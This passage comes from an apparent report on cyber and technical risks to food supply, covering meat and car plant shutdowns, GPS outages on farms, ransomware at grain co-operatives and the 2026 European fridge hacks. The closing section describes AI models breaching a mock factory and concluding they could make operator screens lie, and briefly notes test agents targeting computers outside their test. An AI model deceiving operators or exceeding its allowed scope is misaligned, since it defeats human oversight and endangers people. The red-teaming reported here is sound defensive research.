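|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 1% | 400 |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | 12% | 33 |
| 3 | 30% | 7% | 23% | 17 |
| 5 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 9 |

The second closure makes the shortfall twelve times as large, because the other mills are already using all their spare capacity to cover the first. Each further closure adds 11 percentage points to the shortfall. American beef plants would run out of spare capacity quickly. JBS and Tyson together had about 45% of national capacity in 2021, so if both had stopped, the remaining plants would have needed to raise their output by about four-fifths to make up the loss.

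Stéphane Hallegatte (2008) found a similar threshold in *An Adaptive Regional Input-Output Model and Its Application to the Assessment of the Economic Cost of Katrina*. His model links Louisiana's industries by what they buy from each other and limits how much each can produce. He estimated the hurricane's total cost at $149 billion, including $107 billion of direct damage. In the model, total losses grew faster than direct damage once direct damage passed $50 billion, and were twice the direct damage when it exceeded $200 billion. Those ratios do not apply to a cyberattack, which usually leaves buildings and machines intact, but factories have limited spare capacity in either case.

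A large shock can also travel further along supply chains than a small one. The study of NotPetya found losses among the victims' customers but no measurable losses beyond them. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) found that the 2011 earthquake in Japan also harmed indirect suppliers and customers, several steps along the supply chain from firms in the disaster area. It estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

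The damage from a stoppage depends heavily on how replaceable the missing product is. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, found that natural disasters at American suppliers hurt customers most when the supplier made a specialised product, and that the customers' other suppliers lost business too. JLR had this problem again in spring 2026, when a fire at a major component supplier contributed to a 9.2% fall in its quarterly deliveries to dealers (JLR, 2026).

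Losses can grow more slowly than the number of firms attacked. If attackers had also stopped JLR's sunroof supplier in September 2025, British car production would have fallen hardly any further, because JLR needed no sunroofs that month. Ten attacks within one supply chain may therefore do little more damage than one attack on its most important company, provided that the victims recover at about the same time. Attacks on ten competitors are more dangerous for customers, who then cannot switch to another supplier.

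Rescue money would also be harder to find. Ten guarantees the size of JLR's would total £15 billion, and UK Export Finance did not know even one carmaker's supply chain well enough to direct the money.

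## Farm machines that depend on remote software and satellite signals

Farms are harder to shut down all at once than car factories, because there are so many of them and each has its own fields, machines and workers. However, thousands of farms now rely on the same satellite signals, machine makers and software suppliers. One afternoon in May 2024, in the middle of corn planting, a solar storm disrupted satellite guidance across the American Midwest.

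### What the software does

A modern tractor can steer itself in parallel lines across a field using GPS or another satellite positioning system. GPS alone is too imprecise for planting, so the tractor also receives a correction signal from another satellite or a ground station, which can reduce the error to less than an inch. The driver still turns the tractor at the edge of the field and avoids obstacles. Planters and sprayers use the same position data to shut off individual rows or nozzles over ground they have already covered, which saves seed and chemicals.

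Livestock farms also depend on software. *Hackers, barns, and breakfast* (Neethirajan, 2026) describes robots that milk cows without a worker and ventilation systems that control the air in poultry barns around the clock. A manager at the security company Fortinet says in The Citizen's *Forget El Niño, South Africa's harvest faces a new threat beyond drought* (2026) that irrigation machines on many commercial farms adjust themselves by the minute. At some grain stores, a computer reads a card on the side of each arriving truck.

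Big farms use these tools far more than small ones. In 2023, 70% of large American crop farms and 52% of midsize ones had self-steering equipment, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Agriculture Dive puts the share for small farms at 9%. The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) found that 22% of all farms used any such precision tool in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. It is unclear why the share fell. That survey counts any place with $1,000 of yearly sales as a farm, so it includes many that grow very little. The share of land matters more for the food supply, and the latest national figures show that farmers use automated guidance on 72% of planted land, according to Griffin, Knipp and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the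 Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA*.

Farmers can still do much of this work by hand. A combine harvester cuts grain without guidance and loses only the location data for its yield maps, according to farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* (2024). A driver can steer a sprayer but will waste chemicals where the passes overlap. Planting is harder because planters used to have physical markers that showed the driver where the next pass should go, but GPS made them unnecessary and manufacturers built much wider planters without them. Michelle O'Connor, a Minnesota corn farmer, said in MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026) that her John Deere has no switch for manual planting. Milking robots may also be hard to replace, because farms buy them to save labour and may no longer have enough people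 to milk the herd.

### Locking a tractor from a distance

In 2022 Russian troops took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. Some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that they had been locked remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Their story relies on one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and later accounts differ. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, reports that only some of the machines were locked. Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealer with locking them, while Precision Farming Dealer credits the manufacturer.

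The case suggests that a remote command can disable a tractor from hundreds of miles away. It was not a hack, because whoever sent the command had permission to use the system. An attacker would need to gain the same control, and would preferably have it over thousands of machines at once.

In August 2021 a hacker known as Sick Codes told the DEF CON security conference that he and his colleagues had broken into Deere's online control centre and could command some connected machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Deere's security chief denied that these weaknesses had threatened customers or their machines. Sick Codes also found flaws at Case IH, another large manufacturer, and both companies fixed the problems. ThreatBeat's *Hackers make hay?* reports that other researchers could watch tens of thousands of smart tractors around the world and take full control of any of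 them.

None of these demonstrations stopped work on a farm. So far, criminals have harmed farming mainly through office systems. The intrusions of October 2026 included a Deere website, but taking control of tractors would require much more than breaking into a website.

Driverless machines will give an attacker more to control. Riashy (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency Challenges in Agriculture* that farm machinery stays in service for decades, works in remote places with unreliable connections, and must operate alongside other brands. A tractor that is often offline may miss a malicious command, but it may also miss security updates that would block such commands. Flammini reports in *Studying cybersecurity in ag equipment* that students and their professor at Dakota State University tested equipment from CNH, which owns Case IH, and concluded that security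 had not been a top priority.

### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, charged particles from several solar eruptions reached the Earth and knocked electrons off atoms in the upper atmosphere. This disturbed layer changed the strength and timing of satellite signals passing through it, and some receivers lost the signals altogether. Position errors reached 30 feet, according to Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers*.

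Farmers reported about four hours of trouble that afternoon and evening, with some effects over the next two days. Some kept planting in crooked rows, without the automatic shut-offs that save seed, while others stopped. Many farmers thought their own machines had broken until they talked to friends. Forecasters had warned airlines and electricity companies about the storm but did not know how badly it could affect farms. The power grid, whose operators had been preparing for such storms for nearly 35 years, kept working reasonably well.

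The storm caused guidance systems on many farms to fail at once, but not all of them failed. Farmers who received corrections from a network of ground stations, or from some of the paid satellite services, reported fewer problems than those who used a single radio tower or the free government signal.

Griffin and colleagues estimated the cost by starting with one farm in Illinois. Its 16-row planter covers 21.2 acres an hour, so four lost hours leave 84.8 acres unplanted. The farmer can plant that field the next day, but this delays all the later fields, which in effect moves 84.8 acres to the end of the planting season. Corn planted in the week of the storm can reach 98% of its maximum yield, compared with 74% for corn planted three weeks later. At 203 bushels an acre and $4 a bushel, the farm loses about $16,500 if it finishes planting three weeks later, or about $2,750 if it finishes one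 week later.

The estimates for 12 Midwestern states range from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many farms had a correction signal that failed, so Griffin and colleagues tried shares from a quarter to three-quarters of the farms with satellite guidance.

Farm Progress (2024) put farmers' losses from the 2024 Gannon space storm at $500 million. *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?* (Klaudt, 2025) put them at $565 million, and MPR News at more than $1 billion. All three draw on the same economist, Terry Griffin of Kansas State University, so the higher figures do not independently confirm a large loss. MPR News also gives an average loss of $17,000 for each affected farm in the High Plains, which is close to the worst case in Griffin's model for a farm in Illinois.

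Even a loss of $1 billion would have had little effect on the food supply. The storm put an average of one or two bushels an acre at risk across all 90.6 million acres of American corn, at most about 1% of a typical Illinois yield.

AI may reduce the harm from the next storm that disrupts GPS. Developers are working on autonomous machines that navigate with cameras and AI instead of GPS, according to farmdoc daily. These machines would remove the shared reliance on GPS, but a fault in their own software could become another shared weakness.

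### A week in May and a week in January

Farming is unusually sensitive to when a failure happens. Suppose guidance had been down for the whole week of 6 to 12 May 2024, and that the Illinois farm's planter would otherwise have worked for ten hours on each of four dry days. The outage would have left 848 acres unplanted that week, and the loss would depend on when the farm could plant them.

| When the farm makes up the planting | Share of maximum yield | Loss on 848 acres |
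|---|---|---|
| 13–19 May | 94% | $27,500 |
| 20–26 May | 84% | $96,400 |
| 27 May–2 June | 74% | $165,300 |

The same failure from 8 to 14 January would not have delayed any corn planting. Griffin told Farm Progress that if the storm had come in January, "no one would have cared from an agriculture perspective".

The losses in May could be smaller than those in the table. The table's yields come from a planning model that includes the difficulty of harvesting a late crop. In University of Illinois figures, which are based on planting alone, yields drop by only ten percentage points between 10 and 31 May. On those figures, the largest loss would be about $69,000.

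In 2024, rain had already delayed planting in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska, so farmers there had little spare machine time. In a dry spring, the same farms might have caught up within days and lost almost nothing.

Livestock farms are vulnerable to disruption all year because cows always need milking and poultry barns always need fresh air. Stored crops are vulnerable in winter too. On 13 November 2026, Britain's National Farmers' Union (NFU) warned of attempted ransomware attacks on the computer-controlled cold stores that growers use for potatoes and vegetables. The union has not confirmed any successful attack or spoiled produce, according to FarmingUK's *NFU warns farmers over ransomware attacks targeting cold stores*.

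The seasons also limit the damage a brief worldwide failure could do to crops. In May, Illinois farmers are planting corn while South African farmers are harvesting theirs, and a combine can work without guidance. A failure would have to last for months or happen twice to stop planting in both hemispheres. Studies that model very large yield losses usually assume a much longer breakdown that also cuts off fuel and fertiliser.

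### Grain co-operatives at harvest time

Ransomware struck New Cooperative, an Iowa grain business, in September 2021, as the harvest began. The cooperative took its network offline and, as a precaution, shut down the soil-mapping software that helps farmers plan irrigation and fertiliser. Staff found other ways to accept grain and send out feed, and farmers recorded their loads on paper tickets, according to The Washington Post's *Russian hackers target Iowa grain co-op in $5.9 million ransomware attack*.

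During talks with the hackers, New Cooperative claimed that its software controlled 40% of the country's grain production and the feeding of 11 million animals. It had a reason to exaggerate, because the gang said it did not attack critical infrastructure. A month later, Iowa's two senators stated as fact in a U.S. Senate letter (2021) that the company controlled 40% of the country's grain distribution, and added that its quick recovery had prevented a crash in grain prices. Economists who spoke to the Post were much less worried. The company handled only a small part of Iowa's harvest, and Chad Hart of Iowa State University expected the attack to have a large effect in central Iowa but a small one nationally.

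In the same week, ransomware hit Crystal Valley, a Minnesota co-operative with eight grain stores. The co-operative could not mix fertiliser or fill orders for animal feed, so neighbouring co-operatives helped grind the feed, according to Reuters' *Minnesota grain handler targeted in ransomware attack* (2021). Kevin Paap, a local farmer, could still deliver his grain, with minor delays.

The FBI's *Ransomware Attacks on Agricultural Cooperatives Potentially Timed to Critical Seasons* (2022) counted six attacks on grain co-operatives between 15 September and 6 October 2021. Some victims had to stop production completely, while others lost only office functions such as email. The attackers used several kinds of ransomware, which suggests that separate criminals chose the same season to strike, although the FBI said only that they might have chosen it deliberately.

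Attacks have become more frequent since then. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an industry group's counts of ransomware incidents in food and agriculture. There were 167 in 2023, 206 in 2024, 295 in 2025 and 227 in 2026 up to July, according to American Greatness' *Hackers Could Poison America's Food Supply, GAO Warns, As Ransomware Attacks Soar* (2026). At that pace, 2026 would end with almost 390.

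Those counts imply a rise of 43% in 2025. *Food and ag sector weathers more ransomware attacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a report from the same group that puts the rise at nearly 23%, compared with 82% across all critical industries. It is unclear why the group's two figures for food and agriculture differ. Both combine farms with food companies, and neither measures how much food production the victims lost.

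The GAO also warned that hackers who took over automated farm systems could give crops too much or too little water, but its example of actual harm was the 2021 attack on slaughterhouses. Sivesind (2026), in *Perishable Security*, reports that the industry group has identified more than 72 active groups of attackers, and lists sensors in grain silos and automatic feeders among their possible ways in.

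The GAO recommended better information sharing, emergency exercises and stronger planning. The US Department of Agriculture rejected both recommendations addressed to it. That same week, the department took some of its software offline after a hack, which delayed loans and payments to farmers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Agriculture Department Hack Raises Fears Over Food Safety Data*.

### Could farm AI fail everywhere at once?

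Asaf Tzachor and four colleagues argued in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 that AI could make farm failures larger and more closely linked. They expected commercial farmers to come to depend on a few AI platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. An attack on one platform, or an accident, could then affect huge areas of cropland. If the same program sets the amount of fertiliser for a single crop across a whole region, one error could damage the soil and the harvest on every farm that uses it. They also feared that automated systems might react to each other faster than people could step in, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes.

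The paper warns of these risks but does not estimate how likely they are. Its choice of platforms is also weak, because TensorFlow and PyTorch are toolkits for building AI models, and two companies can use the same toolkit to build very different products. A flaw in the toolkit could affect both products, but a bad decision about fertiliser in one would not normally affect the other.

Farm AI is also quite varied at present. CSIS's *AI and Global Food Security* (2026), a summary of a July 2026 meeting of companies, researchers and officials, reports that effective AI tools are often highly local and hard to use elsewhere. A program tuned to one region's soil and weather is unlikely to run half the world's fields, which limits the damage one failure could do. But developers want to sell their tools more widely, so this protection may weaken.

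The machines and the services behind them are less varied. Deere is the world's largest maker of farm machinery, according to DW, and Deere, Case IH and Trimble all sell their own correction signals. A hostile update from one of these companies could reach many farms in the same week. An attack on a manufacturer's factories would do less immediate harm. When ransomware disrupted production in 2022 at AGCO, another big machinery maker, farmers still had their existing tractors.

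Rival brands can also contain the same parts. A British group, the Coalition on Secure Technology, warned in 2026 that tractors, drones and irrigation equipment often connect to the internet through Chinese-made modules, which somebody might use to disable the machines remotely. The group also complained that the British government does not know how many farm systems contain such parts, according to National Herald's *Chinese components in connected farm equipment pose risk to UK food security*. The article describes no farm that has been sabotaged this way.

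Attacks on shared office software have already reached farm businesses. In July 2021 an attack on a business software company spread ransomware to several agricultural co-operatives among its customers, according to the FBI. In June 2024 criminals attacked CDK, which supplies software that farm equipment dealers use to manage their stock. Some Canadian dealers worked with pen and paper for a week, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *Some farm dealerships back online after cyber attack* (2024). The attack did not damage tractors, but one like it could delay repairs at harvest, when a farmer with a broken combine needs a dealer to find the right part quickly.

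## The attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Europe, October and November 2026

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French food businesses and heated fridges and freezers until the food spoiled. Three weeks later, similar attacks struck more than 100 businesses elsewhere in Europe. The earlier attacks on JBS, Asahi and New Cooperative had each stopped a single company, whereas these reached the machines of rival chains on the same night. The refrigeration attacks caused no general shortage, and no investigator has publicly confirmed that the hackers used AI.

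### Israel, the United States, then France

An attack in Israel in May did more lasting damage to a single site than anything reported later in Europe. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) describes how office printers at a large food plant began printing threatening messages, and employees found a program designed to erase the company's data. An engineer smelled smoke and found broken compressors and spoiled food in the industrial freezers. The plant stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad. Profero, the Israeli security company that responded to the attack, blamed Iranian military hackers who call themselves Cyber Isnaad Front.

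In late August, food spoiled at grocery stores on American military bases. The Korea Times' *Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* put the number of stores at about a dozen, while The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* later put it at half a dozen or more. Military investigators are treating the spoilage as a suspected cyberattack, and one person familiar with the case told Reuters that Iran is a suspect. The Pentagon has not publicly concluded that hackers were responsible, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

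The October attack in France was much larger. A freezer that is switched off warms only to room temperature, but commercial freezers also contain a source of heat. The controller regularly pauses the cooling and uses this heat to melt frost on the coils. The hackers made these defrost cycles run through the night, as Khaleej Times' *Could a French supermarket-type cyberattack happen in the UAE?* (2026) explains. The owner of the Intermarché chain said that fridges at around 150 of its shops stayed at 50°C for six hours, and that staff threw away all the affected food. At least 15 fires broke out across France.

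Some temperatures in news reports are settings rather than measured temperatures. During the second wave, a butcher in Athens found a unit set to 150°C, but the meat was unharmed. His staff had noticed the problem early in the morning, and a technician regained control after two hours, according to The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026).

Few French shops had anyone watching at that hour, and the hackers had disabled automatic alerts, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026). Prabhu Ramachandran, head of the building software company Facilio, told Khaleej Times that the controller running each fridge was also the device that reported whether the fridge was working. A separate thermometer with its own alarm would have avoided that weakness.

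### How many shops and countries

The number of French shops reported as affected rose for three days and then settled. On 12 October retailers reported that at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and more than 100 Coopérative U shops were affected, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). The next day's figures were about 150 shops for Intermarché (which may leave out Netto), 80 for Carrefour and about 25 for Monoprix (5% of its 490 shops). With 100 for Coopérative U, these add up to roughly 355, close to the top of the range of 250 to 350 given in the French press at the time.

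By 15 October the total was about 700, according to *Supermarket Refrigeration Attack Widens to Copeland, Dixell Controllers* (Kovacs, 2026). The Paris prosecutor and the French government later gave the same number. The 700 include butchers, a slaughterhouse and several cooperative factories as well as supermarkets, according to *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (Techniques de l'Ingénieur, 2026). Headlines often call them all supermarkets.

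Whether the October attack reached other countries is less certain. An analyst at the security company Sekoia named Spain, Portugal, Poland, Germany and Belgium as affected, but France's official findings cover only French sites. The Dutch grocer Ahold Delhaize had a cyber incident at the time that stopped home deliveries, but the company saw no reason to connect it with the attack on French fridges.

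The second wave began around midnight on 1 November. The table combines figures from TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* and Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* (2026).

| Chain | Country | Shops with trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Delhaize | Belgium and Luxembourg | About 40 |
| ICA | Sweden | 23, of which 8 had to discard food |
| SuperValu | Ireland | 13 |
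| Coop | Sweden | 7 |
| Spar (Colruyt Group) | Belgium | 5 |
| K Group | Finland | "Only a handful" of 1,100, cause unconfirmed |

The total is about 88 without the Finnish shops. Carrefour shops in Belgium and businesses in several other countries bring it above 100. UA.News, summarising a report in Fortune, gives at least 115 supermarkets. These totals probably overstate the spoilage, since nearly two-thirds of ICA's affected shops did not have to throw food away.

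News reports put the number of countries in the second wave at six to eleven, excluding France. Early lists differed partly because some included Italy and others included Finland and the Netherlands. Later reports added Greece, Romania and Britain. Together, the reports name eleven countries: Belgium, Britain, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. That matches the "at least 11" in Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026), although the Finnish case remains unconfirmed.

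### Why so many shops failed at once

Rival supermarkets buy their refrigeration controllers from the same few manufacturers. Many of the French shops used equipment from the Danish company Danfoss, and others used controllers from the American company Copeland and its Italian brand Dixell. Hackers who got into one shop's system could therefore use much the same method at hundreds of others.

The designers of these controllers expected technicians to adjust them in the shop. Retailers later connected them to the internet so that maintenance companies could work remotely. According to Infosecurity Magazine, European food safety rules also require shops to keep timed temperature records and have an alarm for abnormal warming. An online system makes both easier. The control page should be on a private network, but in many shops anyone on the internet could reach it.

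Vincent Strubel, head of the French cyber security agency ANSSI, blamed "basic security shortcomings", including weak passwords, according to The Korea Times' *Caught cold* (2026). Much of the equipment was also too old to receive security updates. Danfoss had stopped supporting one of the affected models in 2016 and another in 2021, but the shops kept using them because they still cooled food.

Neither the shops nor the manufacturers had much incentive to solve the problem before the attacks. A researcher at the security company Forescout suggested in Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* that some owners may have decided that replacing the controllers would cost more than an attack. Manufacturers have no legal duty to repair these older products. An EU law will impose stricter requirements from December 2027, but *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers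 across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that Danfoss had cited new European legislation as a reason to end support for old models. Continuing to support them would have brought new obligations to maintain their security.

Sabcobel, a Belgian company that installs refrigeration equipment, said that most of its customers moved to a secure connection after the October attack in France. During the second wave, it knew of about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages. *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a full repair requires physical changes to the units as well as new software.

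Many other owners did nothing or did not know that their systems were exposed. Forescout found nearly 5,000 Danfoss systems openly reachable in the week before the second wave, and another company, Rapid7, counted nearly 1,000 afterwards. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the two companies may have counted differently.

Shops outside a chain's central network seem to have been especially vulnerable. All 23 of the ICA shops had connected their refrigeration outside the company-managed network, and the five Spar shops in Belgium belonged to independent owners with their own refrigeration systems. Central management may have protected other shops, because a chain with one well-run network can close an exposed connection in every shop, while an independent shopkeeper may not know the connection exists. In the CrowdStrike and Microsoft failures, by contrast, a central supplier spread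 one fault to its customers.

The French attack therefore combined a common-mode weakness with deliberate coordination. The hackers could automate the work, but they still had to reach each site separately.

### France's case against Iran

On 9 November France blamed the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The report making the accusation was by a government centre that brings together ANSSI, the military's cyber command and the intelligence services. American agencies call the unit CyberAv3ngers. In 2023 it broke into controllers at US water facilities, which were also reachable from the internet, and many of which had default passwords.

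The French case rests partly on the servers and other internet infrastructure used in the fridge attack. Hackers had also used this infrastructure to search for industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, and Shahid Kaveh had run large searches of the same kind since April. At the same time as the fridge attack, hackers attacked Schneider equipment at several small French hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. Investigators also found traces of Farsi in the attack infrastructure, and CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet that France ties to the unit, publicised the operation on 13 October. The Paris prosecutor also said that some internet addresses led back to devices in Iran, according to ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks*.

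The shared infrastructure is probably the strongest of this evidence. Another country's hackers could have planted the few words of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet could have claimed somebody else's attack, since it was in the news by 13 October. A video from early October, just before the French fridges failed, is harder to dismiss. In it, Cyber Isnaad Front, which France lists as one of Shahid Kaveh's cover names, boasted of the attack on the Israeli food plant and included a taunt in French.

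Outsiders cannot fully check the French conclusion. Reuters could not establish exactly how the investigators reached it, but three people told the agency that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attack at least two weeks before France did.

Iran rejected the charge on 10 November as "baseless and one-sided". Its foreign ministry mocked France as "a government that cannot even manage the temperature of its own refrigerators". A Revolutionary Guards spokesman later suggested that Israel was using the accusation to turn Europe against Iran, and warned France of a "false flag" trap, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard warns France of Israeli ‘false flag’ trap*.

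If Shahid Kaveh carried out the attacks, another state may have hired it to do so. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, raised this possibility in The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks*. She thought the choice of targets looked more Russian than Iranian, but offered no direct evidence of Russian involvement. An Israeli security specialist told the same newspaper that the Guards' senior leadership would have had to approve the operation in any case.

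No government had blamed anyone for the second wave by late November. The method was much the same as in France, so Shahid Kaveh could have struck again, but the October attack had also shown others which equipment was vulnerable, and somebody could have copied it. Forescout had counted more than 20 confirmed attacks on refrigeration systems in 2026, many with links to pro-Russian activists, so other groups had the interest and the ability. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said that in this kind of break-in a teenager and an intelligence service "would look much the same from the defender's side".

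### Whether the hackers used AI

The October attack was probably automated. A technician at a supermarket near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, faster than anyone could type them. An ordinary script can do this without AI. Shahid Kaveh has had scripts that can control industrial equipment from Siemens and Rockwell since June 2024, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026).

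In October, French investigators had not established whether AI played any part. On 2 November Belgium's cyber security centre said it did not know whether AI was used in the second wave, although it had recently seen a huge rise in cases where hackers used AI to find and exploit weaknesses. Two days later the Associated Press reported that experts saw no evidence of AI in the attacks. The evidence France published on 9 November pointed to Iran but not to AI, and no confirmation had followed by the end of the month.

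None of the main tasks in these attacks required AI, though it could have helped with all of them. Public search services already list devices with exposed control pages, weak passwords made many logins easy, and a script can repeat a working attack at the next shop. AI would help more against equipment with unknown flaws, or against shops whose different systems each required a different method.

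In a speech on 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the danger came from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which AI now lets attackers find and exploit much more widely. His agency expects ransomware gangs to use AI against British targets by 2028, according to LBC's *UK meat processing firms hit amid fridge and freezer cyber attacks*.

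### Why no general shortage followed

The French losses came to tens of millions of euros. A total of €20 million to €90 million would average about €29,000 to €129,000 for each of the 700 sites, which is broadly consistent with individual reports. Some shops lost as much as €220,000, according to El Español's *De la industria al supermercado* (2026), and the owner of a Belgian butcher's shop lost about €15,000 of meat in the second wave. Many cyber insurance policies exclude spoiled stock and physical damage, so some retailers may have to bear much of the cost themselves.

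But France has about 10,000 supermarkets. Even if all 700 sites had been supermarkets, 93% would have been unaffected. Those shops would have needed to sell about 7.5% more chilled and frozen food than usual (7 ÷ 93) to serve every customer. If half the country's supermarkets had lost their refrigeration, the others would have had to double their sales of these foods. These figures assume that the affected shops were of average size. They also leave out local difficulties, such as those of a village with one supermarket, which has no spare capacity nearby.

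The amount of food destroyed was also small compared with national supply. If each affected shop held five days' sales of chilled and frozen food and had to discard all of it, the country would have lost 0.35 days' supply of these foods (7% of five days). Flour, rice, tinned food and most drinks were unharmed.

Shops could also restock quickly. HeadTopics' *European Supermarket Cyber Attacks Target Refrigeration Systems* reports that the attackers did not affect refrigeration at the larger processing and storage sites that supply supermarkets. The French list does include a slaughterhouse and some factories, but there are no reports of a large distribution centre losing its stock. Hackers who spoil the food in one such centre could leave hundreds of shops without chilled food to sell, even if the shops' own fridges still work.

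Repairs were usually quick because refrigerators can run without the internet. Most equipment could work again once technicians had disconnected its controller and corrected the settings. Some French shops were operating normally by 13 October, and Delhaize soon reported that its stores and deliveries were back to normal. Repairs would have taken longer if the attackers had also broken the compressors. The Israeli plant alone took more than a week to repair, and seven hundred shops with broken compressors would have been competing for the same parts and technicians.

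Early detection also saved medical supplies. In the second wave, hackers reached cold rooms at three French blood service sites through a supplier's remote monitoring software. Employees moved some of the blood to other cold stores, and the service lost none. Losing even a small amount of stored blood could put patients at risk, unlike losing a small amount of frozen food.

### Britain disconnects its fridges

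Britain seemed less exposed than France because its shops mostly use different equipment. Hackers got into a few British meat processing firms during the second wave, but the NCSC described the national impact as "minimal". Its staff worked through the night to contact organisations whose vulnerable equipment was visible online.

Omega Solutions then found a weakness in controllers from the British manufacturer Resource Data Management (RDM), and the security company Pen Test Partners found more. Ken Munro of Pen Test Partners said the controllers had a weak-password problem similar to the one in Europe, and that criminals or state hackers might find it within days.

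The researchers, government agencies and retailers kept the problem secret while they dealt with it. Over about three weeks, companies took thousands of devices off the open internet. These devices controlled tens of thousands of fridges and freezers in supermarkets, warehouses, restaurants and petrol stations. Eastern Eye reports that some companies disconnected the devices remotely, while others pulled out the cables and told staff to check temperatures by hand. An employee at one large chain said the company took hundreds of devices offline each day for a week.

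RDM disputes how serious the danger was. Its chief executive said the researchers had found the weakness in a test environment and had gone beyond normal procedures, for example by taking the hardware apart. The company found no evidence that hackers had attacked its controllers, but it released security updates and contacted its customers. Nobody has shown that an attack was about to happen, so it is impossible to say how much food the operation saved, but it did remove a route that hackers had just used in other countries.

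Earlier warnings about Danfoss equipment had much less effect. In October 2025 the company told customers that hackers had attacked supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel through its controllers. Fixes for known weaknesses in one newer series had been available since that August. A year later, many European shops still had old or outdated controllers on the open internet.

Two waves of spoiled food helped the British campaign by convincing retailers that the threat was real, and large chains could move IT staff to it from other work. Disconnecting a fridge from the internet is also easier than disconnecting a payment system or an electricity network, because the fridge keeps working. Smaller businesses were harder to reach, and Pen Test Partners said that some could still be exposed, although the problem was largely under control.

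## AI agents as attackers: laboratory tests and real intrusions in 2025 and 2026

On 6 October 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published tests in which AI models broke into a mock factory and moved a robotic arm. Five days later, hackers began heating fridges in French supermarkets, though nobody has shown that AI played any part in that attack. Hackers have used AI in several intrusions since 2025, and in July 2026 AI agents being tested at two organisations targeted computers outside the test. No investigator has publicly linked any of these incidents to a stopped machine.

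### Booz Allen's mock factory

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors and the arm. The network was layered like a working factory's, with barriers between the offices and the production floor. Booz Allen's staff told the models which parts of the network to work on but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment. The company used two leading models, which it declined to name, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

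The models met all eight objectives. In one test, a model got from the outer edge of the network to the production controls in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm, gained full control of it, worked out how far it could safely move and moved it within minutes. Engineers at a real plant would have little chance to intervene in time unless someone was already watching.

The models did the exploring, planning and troubleshooting, but a person had to approve any action that exploited a weakness or had a physical effect. This makes it hard to judge how well the models would have done alone. Waiting for approval slowed the models down, but the person checking may also have caught mistakes that would have alerted the staff of a real factory or broken equipment the attacker still needed.

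Some of the models recovered from their own mistakes. One altered the wrong copy of the operators' screens, which changed nothing in the control room, then found the copy in use and took over the display. It also found that a single computer in the supervisory system had open, trusted connections to 14 devices, including every controller it had identified. Anyone who controlled that computer could reach all 14 at once, a common-mode weakness within one factory. The model concluded that it could command the machines and also "make the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* notes that this was only an inference, and that the test did not show false readings deceiving a real operator.

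The factory's firewalls and the barriers between parts of its network slowed the models and sometimes blocked them, and security software flagged some of the activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In another run, a motor stayed off because its settings reserved the start command for someone at the machine. The models often found another route, but finding one took time that alert staff could use to respond. However, InfoCom reports that the models became harder to detect once they used the equipment's own commands over trusted connections.

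The models mostly used familiar methods, such as ordinary commands and factory-set passwords, that a skilled engineer could also have used. In a single run, they did work that had taken several specialists days. The tests are therefore better evidence that more people could soon carry out such attacks than that the best attackers could do more damage.

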